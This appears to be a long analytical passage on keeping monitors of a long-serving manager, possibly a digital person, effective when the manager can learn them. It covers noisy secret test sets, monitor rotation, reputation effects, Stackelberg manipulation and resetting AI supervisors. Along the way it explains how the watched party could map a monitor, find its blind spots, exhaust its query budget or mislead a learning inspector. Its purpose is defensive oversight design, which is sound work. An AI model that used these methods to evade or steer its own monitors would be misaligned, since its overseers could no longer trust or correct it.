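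*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) reports that efficient methods that add noise can answer about *n*<sup>2</sup> adaptive questions with *n* secret cases, and that no method can answer many more without special assumptions. The paper's own result is that an opponent with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method (one that adds no randomness of its own) fail after only about *n* questions.

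With 1,000 cases and 1,000 answers a day, *n*<sup>2</sup> comes to a million answers, or nearly three years, while *n* comes to one day. These figures are very rough because they ignore constants and logarithms, which can be large. The proof by Cohen and colleagues uses about 94,000 questions for a test of this size, so it guarantees failure within about three months, not within a day. An owner can use the formulas to see how much a larger test would help, but not to set a retirement date.

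The attack on deterministic methods works by elimination. The opponent lists every set of cases that the owner might hold and calculates what the method would answer for each. The opponent then considers a series of questions, in which the first counts almost no cases and each later one adds a case, until the last counts them all. Accurate answers must start near 0 and end near 1, so at some point in the series the answers for most of the possible sets have gone from below one half to above it.

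At least in the simplest version of the problem, adding one case to the question affects only the sets that contain that case. So there must be a question near the crossing point on which the remaining sets disagree, and any accurate answer to it rules out at least a tenth of them. The opponent can repeat this until only the true set remains, then construct a question that the method gets badly wrong. Noise blocks the attack because an unexpected answer no longer proves that a set is wrong.

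No real manager could list every possible set of 1,000 cases, however long they lived. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, deterministic methods can answer about *n*<sup>2</sup> questions from anyone with realistic computing power. Such a method takes a few random bits from the secret cases and stretches them into a long sequence that looks random. The limit on computing power would still apply to a digital person who thinks a thousand times faster than a human. The owner needs noise that the manager can't predict, and a good pseudorandom generator with a secret starting value can supply it.

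Another assumption, that the secret cases are independent of each other, is easier to violate. The paper cites a recent result that correlated data can allow only about *n* questions, even with noise. A plant with a few regular customers might have 1,000 old orders that are variations on thirty. The general proof is also very new, so other researchers have had little time to examine it. It appeared in a revision of a July 2026 paper, and Cohen and colleagues say they obtained it using ChatGPT.

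### Charging only for surprises

The number of questions matters less if most answers reveal very little. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used this idea in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* to design an algorithm called Thresholdout. It uses an open set of cases, which the manager can study freely, and a secret set. It stops after reporting a fixed number of surprising results, called its budget.

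1. It chooses a tolerance, such as 3 percentage points, and adds some random noise to it.
2. When the manager submits a rule, it checks whether any budget is left. If none is, it refuses to answer.
3. It calculates the rule's score on the open cases and on the secret ones, and compares the gap between them with the noisy tolerance plus a fresh amount of noise.
4. If the gap is smaller, it reports the score on the open cases, and the budget stays the same.
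5. If the gap is larger, it reports the score on the secret cases with noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the tolerance.

Suppose a rule gets 92 percent of the open orders right and 91 percent of the secret ones. The algorithm will probably report 92, which the manager could have calculated alone, so the manager learns only that the secret score is close. Another rule, which the manager has adjusted too closely to the open orders, gets 97 percent of those right but 84 percent of the secret ones. The algorithm might report 84.6 and reduce a budget of 50 to 49.

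Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of secret cases, provided that the number of surprises grows more slowly than the square of the number of secret cases. This suggests that a monitor's owner should set its query budget by counting only the responses that surprise the manager. An owner who counted every response would retire the monitor far too early, since most responses are ones the manager already expected.

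However, the formal guarantee requires many secret cases. If the owner wants 95 percent confidence that all 365,000 answers in a year are within 10 points of the truth, the theorem as stated requires about 2.6 million secret cases for each unit of budget. The real requirement is probably much lower, because Dwork and colleagues chose simple formulas over tight ones, but an owner with 1,000 cases would be relying on judgement rather than the theorem.

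Their second algorithm, SparseValidate, shows more simply why rare surprises are safe. It answers each question with only a pass or a fail. If at most ten of a year's 365,000 answers are fails, about 163 bits are enough to record which questions failed, while an arbitrary list of passes and fails would take 365,000 bits. The manager can therefore have learned no more than about 163 bits about the secret cases. With 10,000 secret cases, a standard bound on sampling errors then gives 99 percent confidence that every rule's score on the secret cases is within about 8 percentage points of its true accuracy.

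Dwork and colleagues also note that the open cases only provide a first estimate, which could come from any other source. The monitor could therefore ask the manager to predict each score and reply only if the prediction is clearly wrong. An honest manager who understands the work would rarely use any of the budget. The owner could also deduct from the budget only when a score is worse than predicted, since a manager who is too modest does little harm.

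If the budget is limited, a manager who wants to get rid of the test can use up the budget by submitting fifty bad rules in an hour. An honest manager could also do this by mistake. The algorithm then stops answering, and the owner has to decide whether to approve the next rule without a test. Doing so would reward the manager for exhausting the budget, so the sensible default is to keep the old rules until a new set of secret cases is ready.

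### Hiding the monitor's random choices

Thresholdout gets its guarantee from differential privacy, a standard that computer scientists first developed to protect people whose details are in a database. A method meets this standard if changing one person's record hardly affects the probability of any result. For two databases *S* and *S*′ that differ in one record, and any set of results *T*, the requirement is

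Pr[result from *S* is in *T*] ≤ e<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[result from *S*′ is in *T*] + *δ*.

A small *ε* means the two databases are hard to tell apart, and *δ* allows for a small probability that this protection fails. With *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0, changing one record can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 1.01.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) uses differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal records, to protect a program's random choices. The method runs many copies of a program on the same data, each with its own secret string of random bits, and treats these strings as the records to be protected. No single string has much effect on what the method reports, so the reports reveal little about any of them.

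At the plant, the copies might be 100 detectors that each estimate the total value of this month's risky orders from a different random sample. The monitor publishes one estimate and leaves it unchanged while most of the detectors' estimates are close to it. After each order, the monitor counts the detectors whose estimates are not close, adds noise to the count and compares the result with a noisy threshold of about 50. When the noisy count passes the threshold, the monitor publishes a new estimate, a noisy version of the median of the detectors' estimates. It stops after a set number of changes.

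The number of copies needed grows only with the square root of the number of changes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, 10,000 changes require on the order of 100 copies, while a simpler method that uses a fresh copy after each change needs 10,000. Woodruff and Zhou's survey treats this as one of the main ways to build programs that stay accurate when their outputs influence their inputs.

The square root arises because small leaks partly cancel, as the noise sometimes points towards the truth and sometimes away from it. Suppose each of 1,000 responses has an *ε* of 0.01. If the owner accepts a *δ* of one in a million, the theorem that Hassidim and colleagues use gives a total *ε* of only about 1.9, which allows a probability to change by a factor between 6 and 7. Simply adding the leaks would give a total of 10, which allows a factor of 22,000 and protects almost nothing. The same cancellation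 allows a noisy test to answer about *n*<sup>2</sup> questions instead of *n*.

### Averages and single acts

These theorems are about estimating averages, but a monitor often has to judge a single act. Some noise in an average is tolerable. If a screening rule gets 91 percent of orders right and the monitor reports 93 percent, the owner loses very little. But if the monitor protects its secrets by reversing 5 percent of its verdicts at random, it releases one in twenty of the dangerous parts it has correctly identified.

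An average score also hides rare failures. If one order in a million is an attempt to obtain a forbidden part, a rule that approves every such attempt can score 99.9999 percent, and a secret test of 1,000 typical orders will almost certainly include no attempts. The owner can add invented attempts to the test, but these show only how well the rule handles attempts the owner thought of.

The method of Hassidim and colleagues has a similar problem with single acts. It works because no one detector can change the result much. If 99 detectors pass an order and one flags a forged licence, the noisy median will still be a pass. For a dangerous part, the owner would want an alarm from any one detector to stop the release. But the manager can learn something about a detector from an alarm that depends on it alone, and noise can't hide this without also hiding some real alarms.

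Even if a method protects its secret cases perfectly, its accurate answers may still reveal to the manager that the monitor approves nearly all repair orders. The noise hides which 1,000 orders the owner is holding, but not the monitor's general policy, because the answers are meant to describe how a rule performs on orders in general. A manager can learn that policy at the speed estimated earlier for an unprotected monitor.

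Secret test cases and noisy scores therefore suit decisions based on many orders, such as whether to approve a new screening rule or which kinds of order need more reviewers. For acts that nobody can undo, the owner needs checks that still work when the manager understands them, such as a machine that can't cut the forbidden material or a phone call to the licensing authority. Secret detectors can add to these checks, but their alarms are rare and surprising, and such responses use up a budget. An owner who relies on secret detectors should have replacements ready before the first alarm.

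## Replacing monitors before they are understood

Rotation works only if the new monitor arrives before the manager has learned enough about the old one to profit, and only if the two monitors differ enough that this knowledge is of little use. The police in Rajasthan moved the same checkpoint from road to road, whereas this kind of rotation replaces the monitor itself.

### Switching to a copy that nobody has seen

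Computer scientists have proved when one form of rotation works. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that keep a running estimate of some quantity as data arrives, using far less memory than storing the data would take. Many of these programs rely on secret random numbers, which may not stay secret for long. One example is the program from the previous section that gives each item a random sign. An adversary who sees its estimates can, with 99 percent probability, push one of them off by more than half. The number of updates this takes is proportional to the number of totals the program keeps, even if the adversary can only add items.

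Their remedy is called sketch switching, after the small random summaries ("sketches") that such programs keep. Suppose the plant's monitor publishes the total value of this year's risky orders, and the owner wants the published figure to be right to within 20 percent.

1. The monitor starts many copies of the program. Each has its own secret random numbers and is accurate to within 2.5 percent on data that doesn't react to its estimates.
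2. Every copy processes every order, but the monitor consults only one of them, the active copy.
3. After each order, the monitor compares the published total with the active copy's estimate. If the published total is within 10 percent of the estimate, it stays as it is.
4. Otherwise, the monitor publishes the active copy's estimate, retires that copy and makes the next one active.

A published total of $1 million stays unchanged while the active copy's estimate rises to $1.05 million and then $1.09 million. When the estimate reaches $1.12 million, the monitor publishes that figure and never uses that copy again.

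Until that moment, the manager sees the same $1 million after every order, whatever the active copy's random numbers are, so the manager's choices can't depend on those numbers. An adaptive adversary is therefore no more dangerous to the active copy than a fixed one, and the ordinary guarantee for fixed data applies. The manager eventually learns something about the copy from its estimate and the timing of the change, but by then the monitor has stopped using that copy.

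The method needs a new copy for every change in the published figure, so it suits figures that change rarely. If the total grows from $1,000 to $100 million over the year, and each published figure is at least 11 percent higher than the last, the figure can change only about 110 times. The paper's general formula gives a more conservative estimate of about 450 copies. All the copies have to run at once, so 110 copies take about 110 times as much memory as one. Each copy also has to be more reliable than a single program would need to be. To keep the chance that any of the 110 fails at 1 percent, each can fail only about once in 11,000 times.

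A figure that goes up and down is much harder to protect, because the manager could raise and lower it repeatedly, using up a copy each time. Individual verdicts are even harder to protect. If a monitor flags 5 percent of 1,000 daily acts at random, its verdict switches between "pass" and "flag" about 95 times a day, so a year would take nearly 35,000 copies. The noisy method of Hassidim and colleagues reduces the number of copies needed to about its square root, but it isn't suitable for judging single acts, as the previous section explained.

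When a total can only grow, the monitor can reuse old copies. It restarts each retired copy with new random numbers and puts it at the back of the queue. A restarted copy has missed all the earlier orders, but these make up at most 1 percent of the total if the total has grown a hundredfold by the copy's next turn. With steps of 11 percent, 44 copies are enough, however long the plant operates.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also describe a way to avoid rotation. If the published figure changes only a few times, the manager can see only a limited number of histories, and one very reliable program can be right in nearly all of them. Suppose the figure changes ten times over 365,000 acts, each time to one of 1,000 values. There are then about 10<sup>79</sup> possible histories. To keep the overall risk of failure to 1 percent, the program's chance of failing on any one history must be below about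 one in 10<sup>81</sup>. No human reviewer could be that reliable, but some programs can be with a reasonable amount of memory, because the memory they need grows only with the logarithm of that number.

### Doubt about who is in charge

Rotation can also preserve a reputation for strictness. As the previous section explained, such a reputation eventually fades under noisy monitoring, because the other side becomes certain of whom it faces. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson (2012) change one assumption by adding a small chance in every round that the long-lived player is secretly replaced.

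Suppose the plant has a head of inspections. The monitor flags 2 percent of acts under a strict head and 1 percent under a lax one. If the manager knows that the same person stays in charge, ten lax years provide about 11,400 nats of evidence that this person is lax. If the head then became strict, each act would provide only about 0.0039 nats of evidence in the other direction, and the manager would need nearly eight years to return to even odds.

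Suppose that each night there is a 0.1 percent chance that the owner secretly appoints a new head, and that one new head in ten is strict. However lax oversight has been, the manager must start each day believing there is at least a 1-in-10,000 chance that a strict head has just taken over. A strict head could raise that estimate to 50 percent in about 2,350 acts, or less than two and a half days.

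Ekmekci and colleagues turn this idea into a lower limit on what the long-lived player can earn. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a survey of the field, give a version that applies after any history. With a replacement probability *r* per round, a share *μ* of strict newcomers and a discount factor *δ*, the player earns on average at least *w*(*x*), where

*x* = (1 − *δ*) ln(1/(*rμ*)) + ln(1/(1 − *r*)).

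Roughly, *x* limits how wrong the other side's predictions can be in an average round, measured in nats, and *w*(*x*) is the worst payoff that such errors allow. When *x* is close to zero, the player earns nearly as much as somebody who is known to be committed. The first term covers the errors a doubtful audience makes before it is convinced, spread over the time the player cares about. This term becomes infinite if nobody is ever replaced. The second term covers the confusion that replacements cause, which grows as they become more frequent. With the plant's figures and a daily discount factor of 0.9999 (about 0.96 a year), *x* is about 0.002 nats a day, far less than the 3.9 nats that a strict day provides.

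Replacing people too often can destroy the effect. *Reputation and Impermanent Types* (Wiseman, 2006) studies a game in which a shop chain is sometimes tough on new competitors and sometimes weak. The chain can keep a reputation for toughness only if each type lasts long enough. Similarly, if a new head of inspections arrived every morning, the manager could learn nothing about today's strictness from yesterday's. Wiseman finds that even when each type lasts long enough, periods when competitors stay away alternate with periods when they enter, so the chain has to renew its reputation from time to time.

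An opportunist can also exploit the renewed doubt. In a model that Mailath and Samuelson adapt from Phelan, a firm's type may change secretly between periods. Some types always give good service, while others do so only when it is profitable. If the chance of a change is 10 percent and half of all changes produce a reliable firm, customers start out believing there is a 5 percent chance that the firm is reliable. Each period of good service raises that estimate, first to 14 percent, then to 30 and then to 59. Once it passes 50 percent, an opportunistic firm is certain to cheat its customers, and it then loses its reputation and starts again. An opportunistic head of inspections could likewise build up a record of strict inspections and then skip them, so the owner still needs proof that the inspections took place.

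These results also assume that everybody knows what share of newcomers are strict. A manager who stays for many decades can estimate this from experience. If one head in ten were strict, thirty lax ones in a row would occur only about 4 percent of the time, so a manager who had seen thirty would suspect that the owner never appoints strict ones. The proof by Ekmekci and colleagues also covers only opponents who stay for one round each. A patient manager may accept a loss to test a new head, so the result is encouraging for the owner but not guaranteed to hold.

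### How often to rotate

If the owner knows the query budget, meaning the number of informative responses that the monitor can safely give, the rotation interval follows from a simple division:

days between changes = query budget ÷ (informative responses per day × number of copies sharing them).

Suppose the manager handles twenty orders a day of a kind that worries the owner. In the earlier example, a manager who began with a million plausible monitors needed about 1,100 responses to identify the right one, which would take 55 days at this rate. To leave a margin, the owner might set the budget at 500 responses and change the monitor every 25 days. By then, a typical wrong candidate is about 4,000 times less likely than the true one, but there are still a million wrong candidates.

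If ten copies of the manager share what they see, the monitor has to be replaced every two and a half days instead of every 25, and with a hundred copies, every six hours. Giving each site a separate monitor doesn't reduce the work, because each monitor then lasts 25 days but ten sites use up ten of them in that time. If building and testing a monitor takes 60 days, monitoring one manager takes three teams and monitoring ten takes 24. Rotation is therefore much more practical when the secret part of the monitor is small and easy to replace.

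The budget also has to account for whichever useful fact is easiest to learn. A manager can find a complete blind spot in about 44 acts, or just over two days at twenty acts a day, long before identifying the whole monitor. The owner can't realistically rotate monitors fast enough to hide such a gap and should repair it instead.

Changing the monitor on fixed dates also causes a problem, because the manager knows exactly how long each discovery will stay useful. If the owner instead changes the monitor with 4 percent probability at the end of each day, the average interval is still 25 days, but there is an 18 percent chance that anything the manager learned five days ago is out of date. If the new monitor would catch a planned violation half the time, the manager's risk of being caught is about 9 percent, which is enough to deter the violation in the earlier example with a 5 percent threshold.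 However, about one monitor in eight would last more than 50 days, so the owner also needs a firm upper limit on how long each monitor is used.

This protection depends on the manager not noticing the change. If the manager can tell from a single innocent order in the morning that the old monitor is still running, the manager knows that it will stay until the evening. Changing monitors at random times of day helps, as does choosing successors that treat ordinary orders alike and differ mainly on doubtful ones. But the more alike two monitors are, the more of what the manager learned about the old one still applies to the new one.

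### When the new monitor is not really new

The proof for sketch switching requires independent copies. Real monitors are rarely independent, because the same people often build them, using the same old orders and the same idea of what a forgery looks like. Suppose the manager has found a trick that works on the current monitor. If each successor has an independent 10 percent chance of sharing the weakness, the trick will last for an average of 1.1 monitors, or 28 days. If the chance is 90 percent, it will last for an average of ten monitors, or 250 days, even though the owner replaces monitors just as often.

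The owner can make successive monitors less alike by giving them different evidence. One monitor might compare payments with bank records, while the next compares them with what arrived at the loading dock. Changing the program's name, its supplier or the wording of its notices may achieve very little. A good check before each change is to test the new monitor on cases the old one is known to have got wrong and count how many it also gets wrong.

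A small pool of monitors has a similar weakness, even if the monitors are very different from each other. Suppose the owner has five monitors and uses them in a fixed order, 25 days each. A single turn gives the manager 500 of the 1,100 responses needed to learn a monitor. But each monitor returns every 125 days, and the manager passes 1,100 responses during that monitor's third turn. After about a year, the manager knows all five monitors and which one is next.

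Choosing the next monitor at random helps somewhat, because a manager who knows all five still has to work out which one is on duty. If they are as hard to tell apart as the lenient and strict monitors were, this takes about 360 responses, or 18 days, which leaves the manager a week of each turn to use the knowledge. The version of sketch switching that reuses copies gives each copy new random numbers before using it again. The owner of a small pool should likewise give each monitor a new secret part before its next turn.

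### What gets lost in a handover

A monitor that has watched the manager for a long time has learned which customers always order late and which supplier has an odd address for an innocent reason. Its successor may have to learn this again. Suppose an experienced monitor raises one false alarm a day, but a new one raises ten a day in its first week. If monitors are replaced every 25 days, an honest manager would face 88 false alarms every 25 days instead of 25. A new monitor may also miss a slow pattern. If somebody orders the parts of a forbidden device over 60 days, at least three monitors will see part of the purchase, and perhaps none will see enough to raise an alarm.

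Regulators of company audits face the same trade-off. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, although member countries can allow longer. American rules require a new lead audit partner after five years but let the firm stay. Supporters of rotation argue that new auditors have no friendships to protect and no earlier approvals to defend. Opponents reply that new auditors don't yet know the business and may miss more in their first years. The American rule is a compromise because the firm keeps its files and much of its experience of the client.

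With short terms, monitors lose a much larger share of their time to learning. An auditor who needs a year to understand a company spends a tenth of a ten-year term learning, while a monitor that needs a week to understand a digital person spends more than a quarter of a 25-day term.

The spare copies in sketch switching largely avoid this problem, because each has processed every order before its turn comes. A plant's owner can do the same by letting the next two monitors watch silently for 50 days. They learn the manager's work, but the manager learns nothing about them because their verdicts have no visible effect. The owner can tell the manager that they exist without revealing how they decide. If a silent monitor spots a dangerous part, it should raise the alarm at once, even though this uses some of its budget.

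Silent observation takes few resources when the monitor is a program, but human reviewers would spend weeks on verdicts that nobody uses. Reviewers also respond to incentives. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025), a study of long-lived players who may lose their position, points out that the chance of replacement affects how much weight they give to the future. A reviewer who expects to leave next week has less reason to trace a difficult invoice. The owner could reduce this problem by judging reviewers partly on what their successors find.

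### Supervisors who are reset

Finnveden and colleagues propose replacement for a different purpose. They ask whether an institution run by AI systems could keep the same goals for a very long time. Its systems would have to learn about the world, which might gradually change their goals. The institution could therefore shift power from systems that have acted and learned for a long time to systems that have hardly changed.

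In an example from Finnveden and colleagues, a researcher has to spend a long time on a subject. Copies who have spent much less time on it supervise the researcher and must approve every new insight or design. They may not understand the value of everything the researcher does, but they can refuse anything catastrophic. Other systems keep re-testing the researcher as it learns. These testers might be influenced by what they see, so the institution resets both them and the researcher if even a few of them suspect this has happened. Finnveden and colleagues ask whether such an institution is feasible, and they warn that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. Resetting the manager raises those problems directly, but an owner could reset only the supervisors, if they are programs with no moral status.

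A clear advantage of resetting a supervisor is that its standards don't drift. Suppose the manager's orders for a restricted material grow by 1 percent a month. A reviewer who compares each order with the last one sees almost no change, but after ten years the orders are 3.3 times as large. A supervisor restored to its original state would compare them with the original amount and notice the increase at once.

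However, resetting a monitor, unlike rotating it, brings back the same habits and blind spots, while the manager remembers every earlier meeting. If the owner resets the supervisor every night, the 500-response budget has to cover all the days together. At twenty orders a day, the manager passes that budget after 25 days and can identify the supervisor after about 55. What the manager learns never goes out of date, because each reset restores the same supervisor. The owner should therefore give the supervisor new random numbers and new test cases after each reset, and still replace its design from time to time.

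A supervisor with no memory also can't tell that it refused the same request yesterday. If each request has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrongly approved, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of thirty will be. Most repeated requests will be innocent, such as those from a manager with an impatient customer, but the risk is the same. A record of past refusals solves this problem, and a running total for each customer solves the similar problem of purchases spread over months.

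Records can replace much of a monitor's memory, but somebody has to decide what goes into them. Reading a year's 365,000 acts at one minute each would take a human reviewer about 6,000 hours, or three working years. Even a fast program may do better with a summary, but a summary can mislead it. Finnveden and colleagues note that a summary can easily make good decisions sound terrible if it leaves out anything crucial. Such a summary can just as easily make bad decisions sound good. For important decisions, they suggest giving several copies of the original system different summaries, with the evidence in different orders, and letting the copies compare their conclusions. At the plant, the summaries should also draw on sources that the manager doesn't control, such as bank statements and the machines' counters. The manager should be able to correct mistakes in the summaries, because a new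 supervisor won't otherwise know that an old accusation turned out to be false.

Short records create a further problem when supervisors have interests of their own. *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* models a market in which newcomers see only the last few periods of a long-lived player's conduct. The people who deal with him know he is an opportunist, yet they trust him more and more. They profit from his growing reputation while it lasts, and their uninformed successors bear the loss. If the plant paid each week's supervisor for a smooth week, supervisors might approve doubtful orders and leave the consequences to their successors.

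Longer records are not always better, though. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) studies a patient seller whose customers remember only a limited number of past periods. Even as their memory gets longer, in some equilibria the seller behaves well only about as often as needed to make trusting him worthwhile. A supervisor with a long file may excuse a new lapse because so much of the file is good, so the owner should decide in advance which lapses call for an investigation regardless of the rest of the file.

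Re-testing is especially limited for a long-lived person. Finnveden and colleagues point out that testers can't easily simulate a situation that builds up over a long time, and that a system able to recognise such situations could behave badly only in them. They propose supervising a system whenever it meets something it has clearly never met in a test. But after ten years at the plant, the manager handles every order with a decade of experience that no test has reproduced. By that standard the supervision would never end, and the owner would have to choose which acts need it most.

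## Adjusting to a person's record without being misled by it

An owner who can't supervise everything will use the manager's record to decide where to look most closely. If payments have been in order for ten years and every problem has involved a part release, it seems sensible to move reviewers from payments to releases, and a program could make such adjustments every day. But a manager who knows that the record affects what gets inspected, and who expects to stay for decades, has a reason to choose today's actions partly for what the monitor will conclude from them.

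### What a learning defender ends up with

Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, sees the policy and chooses the best response. An inspector who announces an inspection rate and has to keep to it is a leader. A leader who knows what the follower wants can work out the best policy in advance; otherwise, the leader can try several policies and infer the follower's aims from the responses.

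*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how easily a follower, here an attacker, can corrupt this inference. In its example, a defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from one on B, and nothing if the guard is there. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, so the attacker expects 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 from A and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 from B. The model assumes that he breaks the tie by attacking A, since the defender can make A the better target by guarding it very slightly less. His attack succeeds with probability 1/4, so the defender loses 1/4 on average.

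Now suppose the defender has to learn the attacker's aims from his choices, and he behaves as if both targets were worth 1 to him. She therefore guards each one half the time. When he attacks A, his average gain doubles to 3/2 and her average loss doubles to 1/2. She can't detect the deception, because he does exactly what somebody with those aims would do.

Guarding each target half the time is the defender's maximin strategy, the one that makes her worst possible result as good as it can be. She could have chosen it without knowing anything about the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that in games of this kind, leading the defender to her maximin strategy is always among the attacker's best options. An owner who spent years studying such a manager's record could therefore end up choosing the same strategy he would have chosen without it.

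The proof leaves out what the attacker loses while the defender is still learning, and it assumes that he never drops the pretence. He also always attacks something, so the model doesn't cover an honest manager. In simulations with randomly generated attackers, Gan and colleagues found that the defender usually lost very little by ignoring manipulation. The loss became large once she also had to consider an attacker whose interests were directly opposed to hers, because every other attacker then did best by imitating that one. An owner is harder to mislead if she can rule out some motives, for instance because the manager has no use for a certain material.

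### Deciding in advance how to use the record

The defender's mistake was to play whatever policy looked best against the attacker she thought she faced. Gan and colleagues propose that she instead commit in advance to a rule for using what she learns, and choose a rule that accounts for attackers who may pretend to be a different kind of attacker.

Suppose the defender thinks that the attacker either values A three times as much as B or values both equally. If he behaves like the first kind, she will guard A and B with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, as before. If he behaves like the second, she will guard A half the time but B only 49 percent of the time. An attacker who really valued both equally would then attack B, so one who prefers A but pretends to value both equally has to attack B too or give himself away. He gets 0.51 by pretending, less than the 0.75 he would get by showing his true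 aims. The rule does the defender little harm, since an attacker who really does value both equally succeeds 51 percent of the time instead of 50.

When the list of possible attackers is finite, the paper's algorithm quickly finds the best such rule, under which no attacker gains by posing as another. In simulations where manipulation had caused large losses, the rule sometimes recovered nearly all of the loss. The plant's owner could do something similar by writing down how inspections will respond to each kind of record, then checking what a manager would gain by faking it.

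*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows how far deception can go in general. One of its examples can be retold in terms of pay. A manager's job produces a profit of 1, and the owner announces what share he will keep. The manager can accept the rest or leave for another job worth 0.2. An owner who knows this keeps 0.8. But if the manager consistently acts as if the other job were worth 1, the owner has to offer the whole profit and keeps nothing.

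The general theorem is that a follower can bring about an outcome by deception if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least the maximin payoff, which in the story is zero. To do this, the follower acts roughly like someone who would respond to every policy but one in the way that hurts the leader most. Deception can therefore wipe out everything the leader hoped to gain from learning, but it can't leave the leader with less than they could have guaranteed without learning. For the plant's owner, this is a reason to pay first for checks that work whatever the manager wants, such as confirming suppliers' bank details.

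A follower who wants to steer the leader also has to know what the leader cares about. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) argues that a follower who sees only his own rewards can't steer the leader, and does best by responding well each time. This gives an owner little protection against a long-serving manager, who needs to understand the owner's priorities to do the job. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) also shows that a follower can learn enough about the leader's payoffs through a manageable number of experiments. The method requires the leader to believe each attempt comes from a different person, as a website might if one user opened many accounts. An owner with many copies of the manager should therefore keep track of which copy did what.

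### When the monitor becomes the follower

A monitor that only adapts to what it sees gives up the leader's position. Many learning programs have a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that their long-run average result is at least about as good as if they had stuck to the best single choice throughout. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that a player who keeps to a fixed strategy against any such program can get the result they would get as the leader of a Stackelberg game.

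Suppose, as in an earlier example, that an inspection costs the owner 1 and catching a violation is worth 50. If the manager cheats at random in 1.9 percent of acts, an inspection brings in 0.95 on average, so a no-regret program will learn that inspections cost more than they bring in and will almost stop making them. The manager then gets away with nearly all of 19 violations a day. The program has no regret, because more inspections would have lost money if the manager had kept cheating at the same rate. But it doesn't account for how a firm policy would have changed the manager's behavior.

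The manager can also make strict inspection look worse for the owner than it is. Yu and Chen give a table of payoffs that fits a choice between strict and light inspection. Under strict inspection, the owner gets 0.3 and the manager 0.1 if the manager works normally, and 0.1 and 0.05 if the manager works slowly. Under light inspection, normal work brings the owner 0.2 and the manager 1. If the manager works slowly whenever inspection is strict, a program that learns from the owner's payoffs records 0.1 for strict and 0.2 for light, and settles on light. The manager loses 0.05 per round until the program switches, then gains 0.9 per round compared with working normally under strict inspection.

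Sellers who learn what a regular customer will pay have the same problem. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies advertisers who buy space on web pages thousands of times a day. An advertiser who refuses all but very low prices teaches a no-regret pricing program to charge them, and the better the program learns, the sooner this happens. The seller can limit the loss if the buyer discounts the future more than the seller does. If the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, every pricing program loses an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

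### How long the monitor should wait

If a person benefits from misleading the monitor only in the future, the owner can delay that benefit. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general method. The leader waits *D* rounds before using each response, so a follower who acts against his present interest has to wait that long for any benefit.

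Suppose payoffs in every round lie between 0 and 1, so that no change in the monitor can be worth more than 1 per round to the manager. With a discount factor *δ*, everything the manager could gain from round *D* onwards is worth at most

*δ*<sup>*D*</sup> + *δ*<sup>*D*+1</sup> + *δ*<sup>*D*+2</sup> + … = *δ*<sup>*D*</sup>/(1 − *δ*)

today. If misleading the monitor costs the manager *c* now, it can't be worthwhile when *δ*<sup>*D*</sup>/(1 − *δ*) ≤ *c*. Taking logarithms gives

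*D* ≥ ln(1/(*c*(1 − *δ*))) / ln(1/*δ*).

With a cost of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the delay is ln(10,000)/0.01005, or about 917 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.99999, it is about 1.6 million rounds. In this range, each extra nine in the discount factor multiplies the delay by about twelve, so the monitor has to adapt more slowly to a more patient person.

If each of the manager's 1,000 daily acts is a round, 917 rounds take less than a day and 1.6 million take about 4.4 years. But a manager with a discount factor of 0.99999 per act is still very impatient, valuing a gain a year from now at less than 3 percent of the same gain today. For a manager with a discount factor of 0.95 per year, the formula requires a delay of nearly 400 years. No owner will wait that long, so delay alone can't provide this guarantee against somebody who expects a very long career.

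The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that one misleading act could win the manager the largest possible gain in every later round. If the benefits are worth *G* in total when they begin, the condition is only *δ*<sup>*D*</sup>*G* ≤ *c*. When *G* is twice the cost *c*, the delay *D* must be at least about 13.5 years at a yearly discount factor *δ* of 0.95, and 69 years at 0.99. When *G* is no larger than the cost, no delay is needed. With patient people, the owner therefore achieves much more by limiting the benefits of a good record than by delaying them.

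Waiting still helps with less patient people, and the owner can build the wait into periodic reviews. Haghtalab and colleagues show that running two copies of a batch-learning program in alternate batches makes it always wait at least one batch before using new data, at no more than twice the loss. With yearly reviews, the owner would set this year's inspection rate from the record of the year before last. If the owner used last year's record, good behaviour in late December would reduce inspections in January.

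A slow monitor also detects real trouble late. The owner may want to relax monitoring slowly but tighten it at once, although the theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes the same delay in both directions. Tightening is safest when it adds reviewers instead of moving them from other work. If the owner responds to a burst of problems with part releases by moving reviewers there from payments, a manager who wants less attention on payments has a reason to cause those problems.

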